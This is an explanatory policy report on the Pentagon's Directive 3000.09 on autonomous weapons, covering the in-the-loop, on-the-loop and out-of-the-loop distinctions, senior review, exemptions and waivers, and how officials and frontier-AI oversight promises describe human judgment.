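# Human Judgment and the Human in the Loop: What Military and Frontier AI Oversight Promises Require

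## The terms and the weapons behind the debate

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the United States policy on autonomous weapons, requires that these weapons leave their commanders and operators able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials, companies and news reports often describe the policy as requiring a human in the loop, which would be much stricter. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves the shot, whereas the policy permits some weapons to select and fire at a target without further human approval once activated. The Congressional Research Service (2026) has explicitly told members of Congress that the phrase about human judgment does not mean a human in the loop.

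### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. Three phrases describe where a person stands relative to that cycle, and an email program that answers messages for its owner can illustrate each one.

Suppose the program writes a reply but cannot send it until the owner reads it and presses "send". The owner is in the loop, which means the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. If the program sends replies by itself but first shows each one on the screen for ten seconds beside a cancel button, the owner is on the loop, which means the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the owner switches the program on at bedtime and it answers whatever arrives overnight, the owner is out of the loop, because nobody can approve or stop any particular reply.

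Being on the loop is fragile because it requires the owner to be at the screen and able to read the reply in ten seconds. If the owner goes to make coffee, the arrangement becomes the overnight one, even though the software hasn't changed. A person can also be in the loop for one action and out of it for another, as when a program needs approval to send mail but not to delete it. Even the sleeping owner decided to switch the program on, knowing roughly what sort of mail would come. Whether that decision counts as human judgment over each reply is a small version of much of the dispute over autonomous weapons.

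Civilian agencies also use these terms loosely. In its policy on generative AI, the Department of the Interior (2026) titled a section "Human Oversight and Judgement (Human in the Loop)", as if the two were the same. The section asks users to understand the risks of AI output and apply appropriate judgement. This is sensible advice, but much weaker than requiring a person to act before the software can continue.

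### The Pentagon's three categories

The Department of Defense uses none of the loop terms in its policy. It classifies weapons by who selects the target, where "selection" means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs these categories with the loop terms as follows.

| Pentagon category | What the weapon does after activation | Paired loop term |
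|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself, while an operator can step in and end the engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous | Selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | Human out of the loop |

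The pairing is a useful first guide, but it is inexact in several places. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article of July 2026, describes the match between "semi-autonomous" and "in the loop" as only rough, and the definitions support this. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has to choose the targets, but the weapon may rank them, determine when to fire and steer itself to them. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch. With these, the crew relies on tactics and procedure to make it likely that only the intended target is in view when the seeker turns on. In the email example, this is an owner who names five people and tells the program to write to them at times the program selects, without the owner approving any of the letters.

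The category is even harder to apply to groups of targets. Under the Department of Defense's definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, while a model of tank is not. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that presumably belonged to the formation. If the drones then hit something unlawful, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

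The Pentagon's glossary classes operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, even though the loop terms sound like three separate points on a scale. A manufacturer who says that a product is "not autonomous, because an operator supervises it" therefore contradicts the official definition. Readers also can't tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether anyone is supervising the weapon.

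A weapon may be able to do more on its own than a military lets it do. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can complete a whole mission while a person supervises. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call on whether to attack, which would put that person in the loop. Just Security, which reports both statements, concludes that the users are running what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. STM, the maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. But a 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces with no data link to an operator, and some analysts took this to mean that the drone had acted alone. STM disputes that reading. Such disputes are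 hard to settle from outside because the same hardware is consistent with both accounts.

The Pentagon deals with part of this difficulty by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous when deciding which approvals it needs. The rule does not determine which mode a crew will choose on a given day.

### A weapon that fires by itself: the Phalanx

Weapons that raise these questions have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and seeks out and destroys enemy radars, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security. The Phalanx, a more familiar example, is a gun that United States Navy ships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles and aircraft.

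The Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon with two radars and a computer. One radar searches the air around the ship. When it finds an object, the computer calculates its speed and course and assesses whether it threatens the ship. The other radar then follows the target and the gun's bullets, and the computer corrects the aim to close the distance between them. The gun can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute. Once the radar shows that the target is no longer a threat, the gun stops and the search begins again.

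The crew can set the Phalanx to find and track a target but fire only when an operator gives the command, which puts the operator in the loop. In automatic mode, the Phalanx runs the whole sequence alone while the crew watches and can order it to hold fire. Automatic mode exists because the gun is effective only within roughly a mile, a distance that a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers in about five seconds.

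In the Pentagon's terms, a Phalanx in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The policy treats this sort of weapon most leniently. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire at objects rather than people, do not need senior review, the additional approval by top Pentagon officials that some autonomous weapons must have. The weapon can comply with the policy even though no person approves each burst. Most of the human judgment lies in deciding where, when and with what settings to switch to automatic mode, and the rest lies in the crew's chance to intervene.

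That chance can be slim. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was near the battleship USS Missouri, and the Jarrett's Phalanx gun was in automatic mode with a crew on the loop. When an Iraqi missile approached, the Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. By the usual account, the Jarrett's gun automatically fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

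### What a directive is, and who can change it

The policy's official name is DoD Directive 3000.09. A directive is an order that the department gives to itself, and this one binds the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the rest of the department. Because it is not a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) was the original version, which officials amended in May 2017 and replaced in January 2023.

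In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's senior review. The waiver covers only that review, so weapons must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, to notify Congress of any waiver, and to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements keep Congress informed of changes, perhaps after the fact, but leave the content of the rules to the executive.

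On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Department of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. In mid-August, the department's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text unchanged. The public disputes of early and mid-2026 were about that text. Anyone relying on a promise to "comply with Directive 3000.09" needs to know which version it refers to and whether it covers later changes.

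Some senators want to write part of the policy into law. According to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a summer 2026 report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI unless it incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft does not define that judgment, so enacting it would make the phrase much harder to repeal without making it clearer.

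The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order in September 2025. The orders in the June 2026 memorandum are therefore addressed to the "Secretary of War", while the directive still uses the older name.

### Frontier AI and its promises

Similar questions now arise about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People increasingly use these models as agents, AI systems that carry out a task by taking many actions on their own, such as running code or making purchases. Developers and governments respond with oversight commitments, published promises or legal duties that people will supervise, approve or be able to stop an AI system. The email program above is a very simple agent, and "a human stays in the loop" would be an oversight commitment about it.

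Military and frontier AI oversight overlapped in February and March 2026, when Anthropic rejected changes to a Pentagon contract that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions. The Pentagon's categories are of limited help with such models because its directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A model that reads intelligence reports and suggests targets may well fall outside the directive, even if it heavily influences the attack that follows. Just Security finds it unclear how the categories would apply to AI agents that plan and carry out military steps. CSIS would change the definition so that the software linking detection to attack counts as a weapon system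 in its own right.

### Five questions for any promise

Since neither the loop terms nor the weapon categories cover every case, it helps to put the same plain questions to every promise, military or commercial:

1. Who decides? "A human" is a poor answer. A role with known training and authority is a better one.
2. About what? The person may approve a single action, a group of targets, a whole mission or only the purchase of the system.
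3. When? The decision may come before the action, during it or after the damage.
4. With what power to stop it? Someone who can only watch or file a report does not have any.
5. What would show a breach? There should be some event or record that would prove the promise broken.

A modest civilian rule shows that full answers are possible. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires a responsible individual to confirm, before any distribution or decision, that an AI system's output is correct, fit for use and something they would stand behind. The reviewer must also approve the release. Releasing an output without that approval would be a breach that an auditor could look for.

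The White House memorandum does worse on the third and fourth questions. It calls for "controllable" AI, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A team that repaired the software the day after a wrongful strike could claim to have met that definition. The directive's phrase identifies commanders and operators as the people responsible and the use of force as the subject. On its own, it does not specify when they must decide or what they must be able to stop, and the word "appropriate" makes a breach hard to prove, so a good deal depends on the duties in the rest of the directive.

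## What the Pentagon's autonomy directive requires

In June 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, due by 3 September. No new version had appeared in public by early December, so the January 2023 text still seems to bind the department. The department could have signed a replacement without publishing it, though it cleared both earlier versions for public release.

Outsiders can do little about a missed deadline, because the White House memorandum expressly creates no right enforceable in court. It also gives only general guidance on the update, which must take account of fast-changing AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy. That policy calls for rigorous testing and also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and some officials may well regard the senior review as one of those barriers. "Human judgment" does not appear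 in the memorandum, and "human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, due on the same day as the update, so even a published directive may not contain all the rules.

### The key sentence

The Department of Defense directive applies its human judgment standard to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. These weapons "will be designed to allow" for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" on the part of "commanders and operators". Much of this wording limits the promise.

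"Designed" puts the duty on the people who develop and buy the weapon: the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. They must write doctrine and train crews as well as build hardware. "To allow" means that the weapon must make human judgment possible. The sentence does not specify when a person must act, or require anyone to act at all once the weapon is active. Similarly, a rule that every car must have a brake the driver can reach does not specify when the driver must use it.

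Separate paragraphs of the directive set duties for users. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, any relevant treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, must also use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, operator training, doctrine and approval. This last rule can turn a design choice into a duty in the field. If the department approved a drone on the understanding that an operator confirms every target, a commander who skips the confirmation breaches the directive. But outsiders rarely know which weapons carry such a condition.

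The phrase "commanders and operators" does not specify how the two divide the work. A commander may make most of the judgments hours before launch, leaving the operator little to decide. The judgment is over "the use of force", a broader term than a single shot or target. A commander who sets the area, period and kind of target has exercised some judgment over a use of force, even if the weapon then finds the targets itself. Whether that is enough depends on the meaning of "appropriate", but the directive's glossary defines neither that word nor "human judgment".

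### The American reading of "appropriate"

In an August 2018 working paper for the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, the United States argued that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation. The right level can differ between weapons, domains such as sea and air, kinds of warfare, operational settings, and even the functions of a single weapon.

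The paper also gave a reason for preferring "judgment" to "control". An operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, if they only press a button by reflex to approve whatever strikes the system recommends. On this view, the aim is for the machine to carry out its users' intentions, and automation can sometimes help with that.

Some flexibility is hard to avoid, since a ship's crew with five seconds to react cannot deliberate like a planning staff with five days. The point about the button is also good, and it counts against some arrangements that have a human in the loop. But if the standard varies from case to case, someone has to set it each time, and here the department that wants the weapon does so. The standard also has no stated minimum. When the department released the 2023 text, Michael Horowitz, the official who led the revision, told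 reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to the trade news outlet Breaking Defense. The directive therefore names no weapon for which the appropriate level of judgment would require a person to approve each attack.

### The duties behind the phrase

More definite duties follow the key sentence, and the closest to a hard limit concerns where and when a weapon may fight. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operators intended, and within other relevant constraints. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more operator input before continuing. Suppose a crew launches a munition to hunt for radars in one valley for twenty minutes. If it finds none, it may not search the next valley without more operator input. A tester could check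 this against flight records. But the limits come from the commander's intentions, and the directive sets no maximum, so a weapon could search a whole province for a day and still comply if its commander intended that.

The screens and controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by making clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. They must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Switching a function off does not always stop an attack already under way. Only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let an operator end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. For weapons that contain AI, the department's ethical principles also require the department to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.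 However, a defence official pointed out in the department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), that not every autonomous weapon will contain AI.

The directive requires the services to certify that operators have had the training they need to exercise appropriate judgment. It does not require the same certification for commanders, but the services must provide training and doctrine, and periodically review both, so that commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do. This gap is odd because a commander may set the time, place and targets of an attack by an autonomous weapon, and so do most of the judging.

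Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must look for unanticipated behaviour and test again after changes to the weapon. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. Lawyers must check each weapon the department intends to acquire or modify against domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Their review covers the weapon and its intended use, so it cannot settle whether a later strike is lawful.

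AI weapons must also be consistent with the department's five ethical principles and with its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 2022 plan for putting those principles into practice. The directive tells officials to turn both into "concrete, testable requirements". But in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, reported that 29 of the pathway's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and that the department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials also said that AI weapons and projects do not always adhere closely to the guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible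 AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). One of the standards a weapon has to meet is therefore only partly in place, although this does not prove that any particular weapon breaches the directive.

### What senior reviewers verify

Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions need two further approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding, each from three officials. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior military officer, must give both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A department-wide working group advises them. The Department of Defense requires the officials to verify the following.

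| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise appropriate judgment in the planned use | The system, interface, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed that judgment |
| Limits on engagements | The design keeps to the intended time, area and other limits, or else ends the engagement or returns to an operator | No separate item |
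| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design addresses and minimises them | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data or use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour in time |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and in use, and trained operators can readily understand the interface |
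| AI principles | Plans exist to meet them | Deployment and use will meet them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Officials can approve a weapon at the first review largely on its design and plans, but at the second they need evidence, including a demonstration that people can exercise judgment. That requirement is the most useful part of the process for assessing whether the key sentence has any practical effect. The directive doesn't say how well operators must perform, so a program office could meet the requirement with a trial in which operators face decoys, bad data and too many targets at once, or it might meet it with a well-rehearsed exercise on a clear day.

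The first review comes before formal development. In a major program, formal development starts at a decision called Milestone B, and in others it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the phase for maturing the technology and reducing its risks. Researchers can therefore do a good deal of work before anyone senior has to approve it. The second review comes before fielding, which includes putting even a prototype into operational use, so calling a weapon experimental does not let a service send it to war without that review.

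CSIS described the review as "incredibly rigorous" in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Outsiders can read the review's questions but not the answers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would. Members of Congress should learn more from the annual reports that the law now requires.

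### The exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review under the Department of Defense text:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
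- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment

The two defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, broadly, equipment. The restriction seems to concern what the weapon aims at, so a crewed enemy aircraft presumably counts as materiel even though shooting it down may kill the crew.

An exempt weapon skips only the senior review. The key sentence and the duties on testing, training and law still apply, and the weapon still needs the ordinary purchase approvals. Acquisition guidance must require programs to document why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding, but nothing requires them to publish that document. Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption without specific approval.

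The directive, including its human judgment standard, does not apply to some devices, such as cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. Other rules apply to mines. A mine attacks whatever sets it off, long after the person who laid it has gone, and in that sense soldiers have long used weapons without further human approval.

A program can also avoid the two reviews through a waiver. In cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to grant one. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver. A program with a waiver must still meet the human judgment requirement, but no senior official has to check that it has.

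The waiver has also become broader. The Department of Defense's 2012 version joined the three senior reviewers with "and", where the current text has "or", and it said that the deputy secretary could not waive the legal review. The 2023 text drops that exception. A separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews, so a weapon with a waiver apparently still needs one, but senior officials no longer seem to have to confirm that it took place. LawAI, a research group on AI law, lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of Congress's defence act for fiscal 2026.

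### What the directive counts as a failure

The directive's glossary defines the failures that must be minimised as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended. Listed causes include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys, software mistakes and unanticipated battlefield situations. This definition is usefully broad. If a supervised gun fires at a friendly ship's chaff, as the Phalanx on the USS Jarrett reportedly did in 1991, the program cannot excuse the event by showing that every component worked.

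The directive uses "minimising" in a weaker sense than usual. It means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the glossary adds that it does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. This is reasonable, since a weapon that never engages targets has no military use. But the directive does not specify an acceptable rate or who decides one for a given weapon. It tells the department's research office to set priorities for developing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but not to publish any thresholds.

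An "unintended engagement" is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Because this definition depends on intent, a weapon that hits the building an officer chose has arguably performed as intended, even if the officer chose it based on bad information. The mistake in that case happened earlier, perhaps in software that the directive does not cover.

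### Why targeting software can escape

The 2023 update to the 2012 directive added an exclusion for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This matters a great deal for software that helps people choose targets, though hardly at all for software that schedules aircraft maintenance.

Under the Department of Defense definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find potential targets and point them out to an operator. When the software that does this is part of the weapon, the directive's requirements for testing, interfaces and training apply to it. They probably do not apply when similar software runs on a server at headquarters, reads intelligence reports and produces a list of buildings to strike. If an officer chooses a building from the list and a crew fires a missile at it, the missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, so it needs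 no senior review. The directive regulates only the missile, even though the software may have influenced the decision more than anything inside the missile did. The officer is still bound by the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The directive does not appear to cover current military uses of frontier AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department is not publicly known to be using any frontier model within an autonomous weapon system. Such models do help with targeting. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate a thousand attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran. A promise to follow Directive 3000.09 would therefore place few limits on the publicly known military uses of frontier AI.

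The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The Senate's draft would instead deal with AI-planned attacks by statute. The White House memorandum separately ordered a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. That policy could cover targeting software without a change to the directive.

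### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first directive on 21 November 2012. A 2017 amendment only updated titles and references. By the time the directive's ten-year term ended in 2022, its text had caused confusion in the department. Lawfare, a national security law site, reports that some leaders treated the senior review as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous weapons. The revision was meant to make the process clearer. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and the working group, but imposed no major new limits. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change".

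That is a fair description of the whole, since the key sentence barely changed. Several smaller changes are still worth noting because the next revision may alter the same words again.

| Matter | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| The person | "Human operator", "human-supervised" | "Operator", "operator-supervised" |
| What that person keeps in a semi-autonomous weapon | "Human control" over the choice of targets | "Operator control" over the choice of targets |
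| Target selection | The "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement |
| What testing and training achieve | They "will ensure" proper functioning | They "will provide sufficient confidence" of it |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No express rule |
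| Supervised defence | Crewed platforms and bases, never selecting people as targets | Also uncrewed vehicles and networked defence, against materiel only |

The removal of "human" before "operator" changes little on its own. The Department of Defense glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which excludes software agents, and the key sentence still refers to human judgment. But the older text repeated the word "human" throughout, whereas the protection now depends on one line of the glossary. That line is the first thing to check in a new version, because if a revision let "operator" include software, every later reference to operator input or supervision would change its meaning even if the wording stayed the same.

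The change from "determination" to "identification" could make either more or fewer weapons count as autonomous. Determining that a target is to be engaged sounds like a decision, whereas identifying one sounds closer to recognition. On one reading, a machine that merely recognises a target for attack has now selected it, so more weapons would be autonomous. On another, an operator who confirms what the machine has recognised has now selected the target, so fewer would be. The definition of semi-autonomous weapons also allows them to identify "potential" targets. Officials deciding whether a weapon needs review must therefore distinguish recognising a potential target from identifying a target for engagement, and the difference is slight.

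The removal of the rule on lost communications may have more practical effect. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could not start choosing its own targets when its link to the operator weakened or failed. The current text achieves part of the same result through its definitions of weapon categories. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless another exemption fits. Reviewers can then approve it. The old rule also excluded such a drone from the semi-autonomous exemption, but it described the danger explicitly, so designers could not miss it. The dispute over whether the Kargu-2 attacked in Libya without a data link shows why a reader might want the explicit rule back.

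### Three weapons on the flow chart

Under the Department of Defense flow chart, a proposed weapon goes to senior review unless it meets at least one of four main conditions. The first is that an earlier approval covers it or that it is meant to work only semi-autonomously. The second is that it targets materiel, under an operator's supervision, to defend crewed ships or vehicles, or staffed bases, against attack. The third is that it targets materiel, also under supervision, to defend uncrewed vehicles. The fourth is that it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. A weapon that meets any of these conditions goes through the ordinary approval process.

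**A ship's supervised missile defence.** A new gun detects incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself while the crew watches and can order it to stop. Because it selects its own targets and the crew can stop it, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The answer to the second question is yes, because the ship has a crew, the attack is sudden and the targets are missiles, so the gun needs no senior review. If it were mounted on an uncrewed vessel, the third question would apply instead, and the answer would again be yes. The gun would lose its exemption if it were used against people on a nearby shore. It would also lose the exemption if its design gave the crew no real chance to stop it before it caused unacceptable damage, because it would then no longer count as "operator-supervised".

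Suppose an operator picks out four enemy aircraft flying together and launches a homing missile at them. The missile switches on its seeker in flight, finds the group and homes in on one of the four. No person chose that particular aircraft, but the missile is semi-autonomous and avoids senior review, because the directive's glossary gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a specific target group. Tactics must make it likely that only the chosen flight is in view when the seeker switches on. If an airliner strays into view and the missile hits it, that is an unintended engagement, but the missile remains semi-autonomous because the category depends on what the weapon is intended to do. A missile built to look for other aircraft when it cannot find the chosen flight would belong to a different category, and its makers would need senior approval.

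**A loitering munition sent to find any tank of a given model.** This weapon is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a tank of the model its operator specified before launch. Under the directive's glossary, a particular flight of aircraft is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. The operator has therefore chosen only a class of target, and because the munition selects the individual tank, it is an autonomous weapon. It attacks instead of defending, and its force is lethal. Unless an earlier approval covers it, all four answers are "no" and the munition needs senior approval before development and again before fielding.

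The reviewers could still approve the munition, but only after verifying that it stays within the intended area and period, and that its design and planned use account for risks to things that are not targets, such as a friendly army's tanks of the same model. If the makers changed the design so that an operator had to look at each tank and select it before the munition could strike, the weapon would become semi-autonomous and would no longer need the review. If they kept the original mode as an option, the directive would still treat the weapon as autonomous and require the review, even if every crew intended to use the stricter mode.

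## How officials, companies and critics describe the directive

Under the directive, a munition that selects which tank to strike can enter service once senior officials approve it, and nobody has to approve each strike. Officials have often described a stricter policy. The table compares the directive's text with five of their remarks and with two descriptions by senators that are closer to it. CSIS reported and corrected the two remarks from 2021, which concern the 2012 directive. The unnamed official spoke to NOTUS, and the remarks of 30 April 2026 are in a hearing transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego's description comes from a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

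| Speaker and date | Words | Comparison with the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Marc Pelini, February 2021 | "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop" | Wrong. Some autonomous weapons need senior review, but the directive bans none. |
| General Mike Murray, April 2021 | For lethal effects on people, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process" | The directive has no such rule, though an officer may set a stricter standard. |
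| Unnamed defence official, June 2026 | Under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" | Wrong. The phrase is not in the directive, which covers weapons that attack without further approval. |
| Hegseth, 30 April 2026 | "There is a human in the loop on decisions that are made" | This may describe practice, but the directive does not require it. |
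| Hegseth, 30 April 2026 | "AI is not making lethal decisions" | This depends on what counts as a decision. The directive leaves room for weapons that select and attack targets. |
| Senator Jacky Rosen, 30 April 2026 | Weapons must "be designed to allow" appropriate levels of human judgment | Accurate, and almost word for word. |
| Gallego, 12 June 2026 | Weapons "are geographically delimited in use, allow for termination" | Mostly accurate, though the commander's intentions set the area. |

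### Treating a review as a ban

When Pelini made his remark, he was responsible for capabilities and requirements in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office. He added that a person must be "within the decision cycle at some point". A generous reading of that phrase could include a crew member who switches a defensive gun to automatic, but Pelini thought the policy did not let him go further. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official writing for CSIS in 2022, replied that Pelini was "simply wrong" and that no department policy contained such a requirement. The directive allowed the kind of autonomy that Pelini's office might have wanted and exempted it from senior review.

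The senior review is so demanding that it can look like a ban. In 2022, three top officials had to certify that a weapon met 11 extra requirements, with considerable evidence for each. Allen thought the best proof of the review's rigour was that no part of the department had tried to pass it. But program managers may also have stayed away because they believed the policy forbade their weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) recalls that many people in the Pentagon believed this. He also corrects the misconception that the directive restricts research, prototypes and experiments.

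Allen acknowledged that the review could become close to a ban. Engineers have to retrain machine-learning software as conditions change, and a weapon might never keep up if senior officials had to approve every retraining. He suggested that reviewers approve the method of retraining and testing once, and list in advance the new features that would need another review. In May 2026 he was still correcting the basic misunderstanding of the policy. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026), an ABC News report, quotes him as saying that the policy subjects new offensive autonomous weapons to "additional technical scrutiny and additional procedural scrutiny".

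### Treating a commander's order as approval of each shot

Horowitz says his team deliberately left the phrase "in the loop" out of the directive's 2023 rewrite. In his view, people use it to mean two different things. A commander who authorises force and approves a mission is in the loop in an operational sense, and some commander always does this. Someone who approves a particular shot is in the loop in a tactical sense, which the directive doesn't require. An official who says a human is always in the loop may mean the commander, while most listeners will imagine the person approving the shot.

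In one of Horowitz's cases, a commander authorises force and an operator launches a missile at enemy aircraft where jamming has cut communications. The missile turns on its seeker, finds a target with image-recognition software and destroys it, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz counts both the commander's decision and the launch as human judgment. He then imagines a future version of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed planes that fly alongside a piloted one. A commander sends it into a war zone to attack enemy bombers, and it finds them and fires on its own. The only human judgment he cites here is the commander's decision. An autonomous tank is a harder case because it would face so many different situations and targets on the ground. He expects such a tank to have much more human oversight and a narrower mission, at least until the technology improves greatly.

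None of these cases, except perhaps the tank, would have a human in the loop in the usual sense. The official who spoke to NOTUS seems to have confused the two senses. Directly after the claim about the loop, the official said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. That is correct, but it would also be true of a weapon that picked every target itself. The word "always" is also hard to defend, because the Phalanx has had an automatic mode for decades.

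Horowitz describes appropriate human judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force. This is a sensible reading, but it goes further than the directive, which contains no such definition, and a later official could read it differently. He would also like officials to speak of human responsibility instead of using terms like "human in the loop." That would be more accurate, but it might not tell the public much, because almost any weapon has a responsible commander, even if that commander knew very little about what it would hit.

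In June 2026 Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions about the use of force. On his reading, such a law could still permit the uncrewed plane that hunts bombers.

### Treating current practice as a written rule

Murray's remark shows how one officer's standard can be mistaken for official policy. The general introduced his standard as "where I draw the line" and thought it was well within current policy. He was right, because the directive doesn't stop officers from being stricter than it requires. Breaking Defense reported the remark and then told readers that the requirement was official policy. CSIS corrected both Murray and the outlet.

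Hegseth's remarks in April 2026 have a similar problem. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had raised the bombing of schools in the war with Iran, and Senator Mike Rounds asked whether the military still had the resources to avoid hitting civilians. Hegseth said it did and that a human was in the loop. He called the contrary suggestion "a classic Anthropic talking point".

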